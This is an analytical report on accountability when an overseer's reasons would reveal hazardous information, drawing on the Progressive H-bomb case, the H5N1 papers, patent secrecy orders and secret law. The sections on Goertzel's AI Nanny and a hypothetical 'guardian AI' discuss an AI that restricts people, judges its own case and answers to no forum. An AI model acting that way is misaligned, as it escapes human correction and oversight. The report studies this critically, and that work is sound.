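# Holding an overseer accountable when explaining a restriction would disclose the danger

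## What does accountability require, and why do dangerous reasons obstruct it?

In this report, an overseer is a body, human or artificial, that restricts what others may do, publish or learn in order to prevent grave harm. Examples include a government office that classifies weapons research and a safety board that stops a laboratory from releasing a result. People normally hold such bodies accountable by asking them to explain their decisions. But sometimes an honest explanation would reveal the dangerous knowledge that the overseer is guarding. The overseer then has good reason both to impose the restriction and to withhold the explanation, and everyone else has to decide how far to trust it without one.

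### Explaining, questioning, judging

People use the word "accountability" for almost anything they like in a government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public-administration scholar Mark Bovens proposed a narrower definition: a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and defend what it did, the forum may question the actor and reach a verdict, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be one person, such as a minister or a journalist, or an institution, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office.

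The process usually has three stages. The actor first informs the forum about what it did and, especially after a failure, explains and justifies it. The forum then questions the actor, and may doubt the information or the legitimacy of the conduct. Finally, the forum passes judgment. Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens thinks it should, because an actor who could never face any is only volunteering information. He counts fines, a minister's resignation, a veto of the decision, and even bad publicity as consequences. Someone other than the forum may impose them. Many ombudsmen, for example, have no enforcement powers, so they expose mismanagement and leave parliament to apply pressure.

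Under this definition, accountability differs from transparency and control, which people often confuse with it. Transparency helps by giving forums information, but publishing documents doesn't guarantee that any particular forum will scrutinise them. Control is broader than accountability because it includes orders, budgets and laws that steer an actor beforehand, without the actor having to justify itself to anyone.

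*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The information can be specific, like the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or a general idea whose details a competent person could fill in. Sometimes merely drawing attention to a published fact raises the risk. So an overseer can't always avoid the risk by keeping its explanation short and vague.

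Bostrom's category of information hazards is also broad. It includes embarrassment, and he notes that the police learning a criminal's whereabouts is an information hazard from the criminal's point of view. An official hiding a blunder could therefore truthfully say that disclosure would be hazardous, because it would harm the official. The cases that matter for an overseer are the much smaller class in which disclosure would gravely harm other people.

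A reason is hazard-revealing if stating it would itself pass on the dangerous information. An overseer with such a reason can tell the forum that it issued an order, when, to whom, and under which rule, but it can't justify the order. The accountability process therefore breaks at its first stage, and the later stages lose most of their use. The forum can ask questions, but the overseer must withhold the most useful answers. The forum can still pass judgement and even dismiss the overseer, but without knowing the reason for the order, it has little to go on except the overseer's past record. Bovens points out that actors who expect a bad verdict often adjust their policies in advance. An overseer that expects nobody ever to examine its reasons has less cause to get them right.

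Accountability is still possible, because Bovens's forum need not be the public. A judge or a small committee could hear the reason in private, though each member would be one more person who knows it. A forum that has to keep the secret also can't freely use exposure as a sanction, and exposure is the main sanction available to a body like an ombudsman.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) uses a thought experiment that shows how quickly that second problem arises. In an imagined history, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a few household materials, which is impossible in reality. Szilard wants his colleagues to stop publishing on the subject. He won't persuade many of them without explaining why, but explaining would spread the knowledge further. Suppose he convinces the US government, and it wants to ban nuclear physics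 research outside its own secure facilities. The government then faces the same problem on a larger scale, since it can't publicly disclose its reason in any detail.

### The guardian AI

Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely, unless states acquire far stronger policing powers and global governance becomes far stronger. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI algorithms classify what the wearer is doing, and human "freedom officers" review anything suspicious and decide how to respond. He takes no position on whether such a system would be desirable all things considered.

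Bostrom doesn't explain how anyone would be held accountable for what this system forbids. Human supervisors and AI mechanisms watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom also suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent stakeholders must give permission before the system can operate, and each decision-maker sees only the information she legitimately needs. These are serious safeguards against misuse of the surveillance, but they give a person whom an officer has stopped no way to learn the reason or contest it. In the vignette, the officer may instead call the wearer and ask her to explain herself. In a footnote, Bostrom says that opponents of a secret research ban might object that a government which keeps citing secret information to justify draconian measures becomes "dangerously unaccountable to its citizens", but he doesn't reply to the objection there.

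In *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel explored an "AI Nanny" with mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers. Humanity would build it to delay the singularity (roughly, the arrival of AI vastly beyond human ability), either forever or until people better understood how to make it go well. Goertzel's earlier magazine article, *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), lists the goals that the nanny's builders would program in. These include preventing technologies that threaten its other goals and ceding control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

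Two items on Goertzel's list come close to making the nanny answerable. One is a strong inhibition against actions whose result a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about the action in advance. The other is a mandate to be open-minded when thoughtful humans suggest that the nanny is misinterpreting its goals. Neither obliges it to give anyone a reason for a refusal. The inhibition leaves the nanny to estimate what the majority would think, so it judges its own case. When the reason for a refusal is hazard-revealing, that estimate depends heavily on whether the imagined majority knows the reason or only the refusal, which Goertzel leaves open. The mandate gets critics a hearing, but they would be criticising decisions whose grounds they had never seen. Goertzel concedes that the nanny might misinterpret this mandate too. He replies only "Oops" to the objection that somebody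 could spot a fatal flaw just after launch, when nobody could undo the mistake.

In Bovens's terms, Goertzel's list is control without accountability, because the builders steer the machine beforehand and no forum examines it afterwards. That might be acceptable if we could be very confident in the machine's goals. But LessWrong's entry *Nanny AI* reports an argument by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that building a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a "Friendly" AI, meaning one that reliably acts in humanity's interest. If they're right, the lack of a forum matters a good deal, because a forum could catch errors the builders left in.

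A "guardian AI" here means a hypothetical, very capable AI that alone holds certain dangerous knowledge and restricts others so that they do not acquire it. It combines Szilard's predicament with Goertzel's enforcer. Because nobody else knows the secret, there is no second expert to ask for an opinion on the AI's restrictions, whereas with a human overseer one can at least try to find one.

### A chemist and five claims

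A fictional chemist has found a better way to purify a compound and wants to publish it. An overseer forbids her to publish and tells her only that it cannot give the reason.

The chemist invented the method, but she doesn't know what makes it dangerous, perhaps a use she has never thought of. Explaining the ban on publication would reveal this to her. Withholding the reason therefore protects information that the ban alone does not.

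When the overseer issues its order and declines to explain, it is implicitly making five claims. (The division into five is this reference's own, and none of the works above draws it.)

1. Authority: a rule fixed beforehand allows the overseer to forbid this.
2. Hazard: the danger is real, and as grave as the overseer states.
3. Fit: nothing narrower would do. Cutting one passage from her paper would leave the danger in place, say, and so would sending it only to a few vetted readers.
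4. Need for secrecy: stating the reason would disclose the hazard.
5. Even-handedness: the overseer treats like cases alike, and no other motive is at work.

Any of these can be false while the rest are true. The method might be as dangerous as the overseer believes, but secrecy is pointless if every specialist in the field already knows why. The danger could be real and the secrecy necessary, but the overseer might have let a better-connected laboratory publish much the same thing last year. Or the rest might all be true, but no rule ever gave the overseer power over chemistry papers.

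The claims also differ in how much a reviewer (the person, court or system to which the overseer must answer) would need to know to check them. Someone with no chemistry and no access to the secret could go some way toward checking authority by reading the rule and seeing whether it covers her kind of paper. An outsider can check for even-handedness by looking for patterns in the overseer's other decisions, although it's hard to pick out the like cases without knowing what made this one dangerous. Hazard, fit and the need for secrecy all depend on the guarded fact itself. The need for secrecy is the most awkward claim to check, because the overseer uses it to keep outsiders from testing the other claims, and they can't easily test it either.

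Now suppose that the chemist writes back and asks why. Her overseer could be any of three kinds.

Three kinds of overseer could tell the researcher that publication would be dangerous and that they cannot say more without spreading the danger. An honest and competent overseer says this because it has examined her method and found that it would remove an obstacle to something terrible. A mistaken overseer sincerely believes the paper is dangerous, but it has confused her compound with a similar one. A self-serving overseer knows the paper is harmless, but its officials have friends at a company that sells a rival process, and no other excuse would end her questions as effectively.

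The three answers match word for word, so she cannot learn from the answer which kind of overseer she is dealing with. Suppose that, having received the order, she puts the chances at 70 per cent honest and competent, 20 per cent mistaken and 10 per cent self-serving (the figures are invented). To apply Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, she multiplies each figure by the probability that an overseer of that kind would send this reply, then rescales the results to total 100 per cent. All three would certainly send it, so she multiplies each figure by one and the chances stay the same.

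The order itself may be weak evidence, because a self-serving overseer might forbid papers that an honest one would allow. The researcher can account for that when she sets her starting probabilities. But the explanation gives her no further evidence, and neither would cross-examination. If she asks whether she could publish with one section removed, all three overseers can reply that naming the section would reveal the secret.

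Establishing that the officials are sincere wouldn't help much either. With a perfect lie detector, she could identify the self-serving overseer but couldn't tell the other two apart, because the mistaken overseer believes everything it says, even though it mixed up two compounds.

An honest and competent overseer can't safely say anything that would distinguish it from a self-serving or mistaken one. A forum that penalises every unexplained restriction will therefore penalise some that were justified, but excusing them all would let a self-serving overseer avoid accountability whenever it claimed that an explanation would be dangerous. To do better, the forum needs evidence that only an honest and competent overseer could produce and that doesn't disclose the danger.

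## When does a refusal or its reason give the danger away?

An overseer could justify a ban by telling the chemist, "Your paper would help someone make a weapon." It could also tell her, "The third step of your method would help someone make a weapon, because it removes the impurity that usually ruins one." The second reason reveals much more of the dangerous information, so claim 4, the need for secrecy, can hold for a detailed reason but not for a general one. In real cases, overseers have often given a general reason in public while hiding the particulars, though even the general reason sometimes revealed more than they wanted.

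### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, on how a hydrogen bomb works. The managing editor sent the US Department of Energy a copy to check for technical accuracy. Officials replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data, the legal category for information about nuclear weapons design, and offered to help rewrite that portion. The magazine decided to publish anyway, and the government sued.

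The government put the technical core of its case into secret affidavits, which the judge read in private. The magazine's lawyers could read them after getting security clearances, but couldn't share the contents with their clients. Morland and the editors refused clearances, which would have barred them from discussing the subject they wanted to write about. As a result, they couldn't see the government's detailed argument against their article.

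Judge Robert Warren gave his reasons in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), decided in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. The magazine argued that Morland had merely assembled what any diligent reader could find. The government answered that some of the material had never been public, and that even public information can become dangerous once someone has "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it. In an affidavit for the government, the physicist Hans Bethe stated that the public literature didn't reveal the article's design concepts. Warren agreed. He thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid failed approaches and develop a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he didn't consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes a large industrial base.

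Before ruling, Warren offered the parties a panel of five mediators with security clearances: two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. The parties didn't agree to it, and on 26 March he issued a preliminary injunction against publishing the technical portions.

Warren's opinion is a counterexample to the claim that an overseer can say nothing at all, because he explained the law, the type of danger and his view of the evidence without printing the physics. But the lawsuit itself revealed information. The magazine had asked the government whether the article was accurate, and officials would hardly have gone to court over a design that couldn't work. Warren also found that public sources suggested several possible designs and that none correctly described the type used in American weapons. A foreign weapons designer choosing among those designs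 would have learned from the case that Morland's version deserved attention.

The affidavits gave further hints. *The United States vs. The Progressive*, a set of extracts from both sides' affidavits, includes a statement that certain lines describe "very qualitatively the Teller-Ulam idea", which led to the first successful American hydrogen bombs. A reader who could identify those lines would know which of many published sentences to take seriously.

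The injunction lasted about six months. In September 1979 a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur student of nuclear weapons, that covered much of the same ground as Morland's article. The government then dropped the case because it no longer had a secret to protect. According to Today in Civil Liberties History's *The Secret That Exploded*, the article appeared in the November issue of The Progressive, and independent experts argued that it had never contained a "secret". The Progressive admitted in an editorial note that the article had some technical errors, and added that the attempt to suppress it had led to the disclosure of far more technical information than it contained.

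Warren may still have been right in March, even though Hansen was later able to write his letter. A secret can be real and last only six months, and Warren had argued that a delay is worth something when the weapon is this destructive. But the government's strategy depended on nobody else repeating Morland's work, and its lawsuit gave curious people a reason to try.

### The influenza papers

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu viruses they had mutated. The mutated viruses could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed both papers before publication. In December the board recommended withholding key details, as CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications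 in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* recounts.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) openly gave the board's reason for the redactions, which was that the details would let others make a strain that spreads through the air between mammals. The board wanted the world to know that H5N1 could evolve this way so that health officials could prepare. But an attacker would also learn from this that the project can succeed. Both laboratories had used well-known techniques, so a competent reader of the redacted papers would have known that somebody had already reached the goal and would have had some idea of how to begin. The board accepted that disclosure because it thought the warning was worth more.

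National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* describes a plan to redact the papers and release the full details only to selected scientists, but nobody had a working way to do this. Someone would have had to decide which scientists, in which countries, had a legitimate need for the details, and then stop them from passing the details on. At the end of March 2012 the board was still calling for such a mechanism and noted that many of the obstacles were legal. Without it, redaction would have kept the mutations from the people who monitor flu outbreaks as well as from attackers.

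The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts, new data and a classified briefing. This time it voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some clarifications. The majority thought the mutations in the papers didn't appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and airborne between ferrets. The minority thought Fouchier's modified viruses seemed to spread through the air and to be about as pathogenic as the parent strain, which is known to be highly pathogenic in humans. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that Kawaoka thought a better understanding of the public-health value had swayed the board. Both papers came out by the middle of that year.

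The board's members had all the details and still disagreed about whether the information was dangerous, so showing a reviewer the secret won't necessarily settle claim 2, that the hazard is real. Warren, who had a stack of affidavits, likewise remarked that wise and patriotic people held "diametrically opposite opinions" on the issues. Some of the evidence behind the board's reversal, including the briefing and new epidemiological information, stayed secret, so outsiders could follow the board's argument but couldn't check all of it.

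### A later attempt at sharing

In October 2025, *Science* published a paper by Bruce Wittmann and colleagues with a working version of what the flu board had lacked. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for sequences that encode dangerous proteins. The researchers used AI protein-design tools to rewrite such proteins and found that the software missed many of the rewritten versions. They worked with the software's developers on fixes. The full data would help someone get a dangerous order past the screening, but other researchers need it to test the fixes.

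The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit in Geneva, holds the restricted data and code, sorted into tiers by how hazardous they are. Applicants tell it who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the requests and looks for legitimate researchers with a relevant project. Successful applicants sign usage agreements with non-disclosure terms before they receive anything.

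Here the paper itself explains the danger, so claim 4 covers only the restricted files. Turning down an applicant reveals little, because everyone already knows what kind of material the organisation holds. The refusal concerns the applicant's credentials or project, which she can discuss freely. Outsiders will find it harder to judge whether the committee treats similar applicants alike, but that is an ordinary question about fair procedure.

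This arrangement suits hazards that people can describe safely in general terms. It wouldn't have helped Bostrom's imagined Szilard, because even the general description ("you can do this with household materials") would have revealed most of what was dangerous.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

The flu board gave one-off advice that bound nobody, but American patent law has a permanent, binding system under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Its rules are now in the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*. When the Commissioner of Patents thinks that publishing a private inventor's application might harm national security, he shows it to the defence agencies. If one of them concludes that publication would be harmful, it notifies him, and he must order secrecy and withhold the patent. The agency therefore makes the decision, which it must reaffirm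 every year in peacetime.

The law requires the Commissioner to notify the applicant of the order but doesn't require anyone to give her the reason. She can't easily guess it from the criteria either. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026), a law student's study of the system, reports that the current list of sensitive subjects is classified. The most recent readable version dates from 1971 and includes inflatable boats and solar generators. Someone who invented a raft in the 1970s would have had no warning that officials might treat it as a military matter.

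An inventor under a secrecy order can petition to have it lifted, and can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce if that fails. But USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) confirms that the patent office forwards the petition to the relevant defence agency to decide, so her first complaint goes to the side that wanted the order. The office expects about five petitions a year to lift an order, and about twenty for permission to disclose an invention or for changes to an order. Nestor thinks petitions to lift an order are unlikely to succeed, because the applicant may not know why officials picked her invention.

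Under the U.S. Code, the agency can settle with the inventor or award her up to 75 per cent of the compensation it considers just, and she can then sue for the rest. In 1980 a congressional committee described this right to compensation as "more illusory than real". If she discloses the invention without permission, she risks a fine of up to $10,000 and two years in prison.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, a table of patent-office figures, lists 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024. That year the office imposed 356 new orders, up from 125 the year before, and rescinded 40. Most orders cover work by the government or its contractors. Private inventors received 76 from 2020 to 2024, including 25 in 2023 and none in 2024.

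An outsider can see from these totals that new orders nearly tripled in a year and can ask why, but she can't use them to judge any single order. The low number of rescissions might mean that the agencies choose well, or that they renew orders without much thought.

A private inventor also learns something from a secrecy order. If she thought she had invented a better raft, she now knows that someone in a defence agency sees another use for it. The government can tolerate this because only she and a few colleagues learn of the order, and it can prosecute them for talking. In *The Progressive*'s case, anyone who read a newspaper could learn that the government considered the article dangerous.

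### How ten answers find one secret

The lawsuit and the secrecy order both leaked information because people expect an overseer to restrict dangerous things and leave harmless ones alone. If it does exactly that, people can infer what is dangerous from its decisions, and they need surprisingly few decisions to find a particular secret.

Suppose only the overseer knows which of 1,024 ways to carry out a process is dangerous. It won't name the dangerous option, but it will truthfully answer whether a given group contains it. Someone asks about options 1 to 512 and learns which half contains the dangerous option. He then splits that half into two groups of 256, asks about one of them, and continues in the same way. Each answer halves the number of candidates, so ten answers are enough to identify the dangerous option.

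A questioner can learn as much from refusals as from answers. Suppose the overseer says "no" when a group of options is safe and "I can't discuss that" when it isn't. The refusal then works as a "yes", and ten questions are still enough to find the secret option among 1,024. He can also have ten people ask one question each. He numbers the options from 0 to 1,023 in binary, using ten digits, and each person asks about the options that have a 1 in a different digit position. No single question looks suspicious, but together the replies give the secret option's number. A company that screens DNA orders against a hidden list has a related problem whenever it turns a customer away.

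This is also the best case for the government's argument against *The Progressive* that harmless fragments can add up to a secret. Any one of the ten answers is nearly worthless on its own because it leaves 512 candidates, but all ten together identify the secret. An overseer can therefore be right to withhold an answer that looks trivial.

An overseer can excuse withholding almost any piece of information by arguing that it might be the last one somebody needs to work out the danger. Whether it is depends on what else that person already knows. A reviewer can at least ask the overseer to name, in private, the other pieces and the conclusion they would support together. If the overseer can't do this, its case for withholding the information is weak and rests mainly on suspicion.

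### Giving the same reply every time

One defence is to give every question the same reply. The standard example comes from *Phillippi v. CIA*, which a federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1976. Harriet Phillippi, a journalist, had asked for records of the CIA's efforts to stop the press from reporting on the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship built to recover a sunken Soviet submarine. The agency replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that such records existed. People still call this a "Glomar response".

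To hide whether it has records, an agency must reply "we can neither confirm nor deny" even when it has none. If it said "we have no records" whenever that was true, requesters could infer from the other reply that records exist.

The court required the CIA to go beyond the bare formula and explain in a public affidavit, in as much detail as possible, why it couldn't even confirm that records existed. Phillippi could then challenge that explanation, and the judge was to turn to secret evidence only if the public explanation proved insufficient. In effect, the court asked the CIA to justify only claim 4. The CIA could explain why confirming or denying that records existed would be revealing without doing either.

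Giving the same reply every time works for questions, but an overseer that restricts conduct has to allow some things. It can't forbid all 1,024 options to hide one, at least not without blocking a lot of harmless conduct. But it can forbid some harmless options as decoys. Suppose someone eventually works out the full list of forbidden options and has no reason to suspect one more than another.

| Options forbidden | Harmless ones among them | His chance of guessing the dangerous one | Information given away, in yes-or-no answers |
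|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 10 |
| 32 | 31 | about 3% | 5 |
| 256 | 255 | about 0.4% | 2 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | about 0.1% | 0 |

To hide one more yes-or-no answer's worth of information, the overseer has to forbid twice as many options. The harmless options it forbids as decoys have to look plausible, or an expert will rule them out. The overseer also has to keep the same decoys from year to year. If it picked 31 new ones at random each year, anyone who compared two years' lists would find only the dangerous option and about one harmless option on both.

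Even a good set of decoys protects the secret only from someone who can't test them all. Thirty-two candidates might stop an amateur who has one attempt, but a well-equipped laboratory could try every one.

The more serious problem with decoys is that they weaken accountability. Suppose the chemist's method is one of the 31 decoys. She asks why she can't publish, and the true answer is that her method is harmless and the overseer restricted it to hide a dangerous one. Telling her so would remove her method from the list of candidates. If a reviewer examines it in private, he will find no hazard, but he would find the same if the overseer were protecting a friend's company. Worse, whenever someone shows that a self-serving overseer has restricted something harmless, the overseer can claim it was a decoy.

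A reviewer can tell decoys from favours only by looking at the whole list. He would need to know that the list includes a real danger, and that the overseer chose the decoys by a method fixed in advance and didn't spare anyone's friends. That requires far more access than checking one refusal does.

### Inflated claims and uneven costs

Critics of official secrecy would say that all this takes overseers too much at their word, because officials exaggerate. They have decent evidence. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin contrasted Morland's article with the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that the government had tried to keep out of the newspapers in 1971. As Warren read that case, the government had offered no cogent reason beyond possible embarrassment. Critics make a similar complaint about the accident report the government withheld in *United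 States v. Reynolds*, a 1953 Supreme Court case. The flu board reversed itself within about four months. But the unexplained design of the DES cipher, an American encryption standard from the 1970s, aroused suspicion for years before it turned out to have a sound security reason.

None of this shows how often claims of secrecy are false. People mostly learn about cases in which a secret got out or officials changed their minds, so a justified secret that stayed secret wouldn't be counted.

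Warren answered the worry about exaggeration by pointing to a "disparity of risk" between his two possible mistakes. If he wrongly stopped the magazine from publishing, he would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct him. Nobody could correct a mistaken decision to let it publish, which "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation".

Suppose that releasing something dangerous would be 999 times as bad as restricting something harmless. To minimise expected damage, an overseer should then restrict anything with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. Near that threshold, even an honest and competent overseer would be wrong about 999 times for every time it was right, so a long record of restricting harmless things doesn't prove bad faith. But a self-serving overseer would have the same kind of record, and it would have a strong incentive to claim that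 releasing something dangerous is 999 times as bad when it is really only 9 times as bad.

Warren weighed the whole danger of nuclear war, although he had found that the article might help a medium-sized country get a hydrogen bomb sooner. That harm is serious but much smaller than annihilation, and he should have weighed how long an injunction could delay it. With the flu papers, the NSABB majority worried that withholding the data could jeopardise preparations for a pandemic, so people might have died whether the data were wrongly published or wrongly withheld. When both errors are irreversible, an overseer can't justify its decision just by pointing to the worst harm it might prevent.

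The uneven harms also support less secrecy than overseers tend to ask for. They are a good reason to stop publication first and argue about it afterwards, but a much weaker reason to keep the explanation from a reviewer with a security clearance. That reviewer might leak it, but the added risk is far smaller than the risk of printing it in a magazine.

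## Can people be bound by rules they may not read?

The chemist can check claim 1, authority, only if she can read the rule the overseer relies on. Some overseers hide the rule as well as the reason. American officials, for example, hide the current list of sensitive subjects for patent secrecy orders.

### What counts as secret law

The legal scholar Jonathan Manes (2018), in *Secret Law*, counts a government text as law if it sets out general rules or principles that the relevant officials regard as binding on them. A memorandum, manual or legal opinion can therefore be law, but an instruction to carry out one particular action can't. Such law is secret if the government hasn't officially released it to the general public, even if Congress and the courts have both read it.

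Most secret laws instruct officials but affect other people. The US government's No-Fly List stops people from boarding planes, but the rules for adding a name tell officials, not passengers, what to do. The chemist is in a similar position. She knows exactly what the order forbids her to do, but she may not be able to read the rule that supposedly authorizes the order.

An overseer could hide four different things from her:

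- The rule. Officials may forbid any paper that would give "substantial help" to someone building a chemical weapon, but she never sees that sentence.
- Its interpretation. She can read the sentence, but not the internal memo in which the overseer's lawyers decide that saving a weapon-maker one week's work is substantial help.
- The facts of her case. She can read the sentence and the memo, but not the finding that her third step removes a troublesome impurity.
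- The existence of the decision. Nobody sends her an order. The overseer quietly asks the journal to reject her paper, and she assumes that the referees disliked it.

People tolerate some kinds of secrecy much more readily than others. Manes notes that few of us mind when a judge keeps a particular search warrant secret, but we would mind if the law on searches were secret. Secret decisions cause a different problem, because people can't challenge a decision without showing that it affected them. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a foreign surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and researchers who brought it couldn't prove that the government had intercepted their communications.

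In *(Dys)Functional Secrecy* (2019), Laura Donohue, also a legal scholar, divides the subject slightly differently, into secret deliberation, facts, law and court proceedings. She puts patent secrecy orders under secret facts. Hiding facts can keep people with real grievances out of court, but she thinks hiding law is worse, because she doubts that a government that hides its law from the public has a legal system at all.

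### Deep and shallow secrets

People can also be more or less aware that a secret is being kept from them. In *Deep Secrecy*, David Pozen (2010) adapts a distinction that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew for private disputes. A government secret is shallow if ordinary citizens know that officials are withholding something relevant and have some idea what it is. It is deep if a small group of similar officials hides its existence, so that nobody outside the group can check or influence what they do. Most secrets fall somewhere between, depending on how many and what sorts of people know, how much they know and how early they find out.

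To show why it matters what sorts of people know a secret, Pozen imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister, known only to the agency's leaders and a few White House officials. Telling several Justice Department lawyers would barely enlarge the group, but they might well try to stop the plot, because their main job is to enforce the law, which forbids such assassinations. Similarly, one reviewer from a different institution may do more to restrain an overseer than ten additional members of its own staff.

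If the chemist receives an unexplained order, the secret is shallow. She knows something is being withheld, so she can complain, hire a lawyer or write to her representative. She will do none of this if the secret is deep, as when the journal rejects her paper at the overseer's private request, because she won't know the overseer was involved. Pozen doubts that secret laws are often very deep, because the people who enforce them have to know about them. That reason wouldn't apply to a guardian AI that wrote and enforced its own rules.

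### The argument against secret law

Manes draws on two philosophers who attack secret law at its root. Lon Fuller held that a system of rules has to meet certain moral standards to count as law, and one of his eight standards was that the public must be able to learn the rules. Christopher Kutz argued in "Secret Law and the Value of Publicity" (2009) that rulers who use secret law lose their right to rule, because that right comes from law and has to amount to more than "mere thuggish control". Together they suggest this argument:

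1. A government has a right to rule only if it rules through law and not merely by force.
2. It rules through law only if the people it governs can find out what the law is.
3. People can't find out what a secret law is.
4. So a government has no right to rule through secret law.

A defender of secret law will dispute step 2, because officials can read the rules even if the public can't, so the rules may still restrain the people who apply them. Fuller himself accepted that we must sometimes "bow to grim necessity" and keep a law secret, which makes step 2 a strong presumption with exceptions. Manes doesn't rely on step 2, because defining law as public assumes the answer. His three objections are more practical and concern liberty, democracy and the separation of powers.

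A secret rule makes it hard for people to plan their lives or defend themselves. The chemist might spend two years on a project without knowing that she won't be allowed to publish the results, and when the order comes, she can't argue that the overseer misread its own rule. Manes's main example is the government's terrorist watch lists. For years officials disclosed only that they needed "reasonable suspicion" to add someone, without saying what they had to suspect the person of. An FBI agent who misunderstood a form put a Stanford graduate student on the No-Fly List by mistake. The government fought her lawsuit for eight years, and the error came to light only at trial. Publishing the rules would have let her argue that she met none of the criteria, though it wouldn't have revealed the agent's mistake, which was a secret fact.

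Manes also thinks secret rules deter people from doing lawful things. He cites research by Jonathon Penney, who found that fewer people read Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics after Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, leaked details of the agency's surveillance in 2013. But those readers stayed away after learning more about the surveillance, so the finding is evidence that surveillance deters people, not that secret rules do.

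The democratic objection is that voters can't press for changes to a rule they have never read. In 2002 nobody campaigned against letting interrogators waterboard prisoners, because nobody outside a small circle knew that government lawyers had written an opinion permitting it. At best, Manes says, officials in this position imagine what the public would think, so they answer only to a hypothetical public. According to a post on the Blog of the APA (2026), secrecy also denies citizens their proper role as co-authors of the policies they live under, even when they would have liked the result.

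Secrecy also weakens the institutions that are supposed to check the executive. Legislators who know a secret rule can't hold public hearings or make speeches about it, and their colleagues gain little by fixing a problem that voters have never heard of. Courts seldom examine the rule because people rarely sue over a law they don't know exists.

### Reasons for hiding a rule

Dorota Mokrosinska (2018) observes that most defenders of political secrecy take openness as the default and argue for exceptions. Manes examines four arguments for exceptions that would allow secret law.

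One argument for secret rules is that publishing a rule may disclose the activity it governs. This can be a serious problem for an overseer, because anyone who reads a rule against "any way of removing this impurity from this compound" learns most of the secret. But Manes thinks officials use the argument far too freely. Before Snowden's leaks, the government hid the rules that protected Americans whose messages the NSA picked up while spying on foreigners. Those rules covered what staff could do with the messages, and revealed little about how the agency obtained them. The government also withheld its legal opinions on drone killings while officials discussed the killings with journalists.

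Officials also worry that people will use a published rule to evade it. Tax authorities have an obvious reason not to reveal how they choose whom to audit. But American police forces publish their rules on using force, even though a suspect could exploit them. The chemist's overseer could reasonably hide an instruction to examine every paper that names one of forty compounds, because an author who knew about it could describe a compound without naming it. This risk justifies hiding how staff look for dangerous papers, but not what authors may publish.

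Another argument for secrecy is that officials need privacy to speak frankly, but they can publish a rule they have adopted without exposing the discussions that led to it. Donohue recounts that the delegates who drafted the US Constitution in 1787 kept their debates secret, and that James Madison, a leading delegate, reportedly believed they would never have agreed on a text otherwise. The delegates still made the Constitution itself public, and Manes makes the same distinction for modern legal opinions.

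The remaining argument is that the public would repeal a good law if people knew about it. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2018) defends this openly in *Logically Private Laws*. He calls a law "logically private" if it could not survive, work, do good or be legitimate once it were widely known, because wrongdoers would evade it and the people it protects would misguidedly repeal it. For example, two governments whose citizens hate each other might sign a secret peace treaty while continuing to make hostile speeches. The citizens would enjoy the peace but reject the treaty if they heard of it.

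MacIntosh would allow secret laws in two situations. In what he calls conditions of universal justice, some arrangement would be best for everyone, but people too ignorant or weak-willed to keep to it would ruin it. In conditions of absolute war, no arrangement is best for everyone, and each group may use secret laws to defend itself. He denies that legitimacy requires asking the public. He thinks experts could find out what people want by other means, and elected representatives could oversee the laws without telling voters. He admits that corrupt officials could use the same secrecy to benefit their friends, and relies on oversight and on electing people of good character.

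Manes asks who would decide when insiders may overrule the public, and he doubts that voters are reckless enough to destroy useful laws, as MacIntosh predicts they would. Congress approved most of the controversial programmes of the years after the September 2001 attacks once they became public. These included military commissions and surveillance without warrants, but not torture. This is evidence against MacIntosh's prediction, although it comes from one country in a period when many people were afraid of terrorism.

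Suppose a secret rule lets the chemist's overseer forbid any paper with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. Voters might scrap the rule if they learned how many harmless papers it blocked. MacIntosh could defend hiding the figure if the rule was best for everyone. But the figure wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, so the overseer would be hiding it only from people who might disagree. A self-serving overseer would want to hide it for the same reason.

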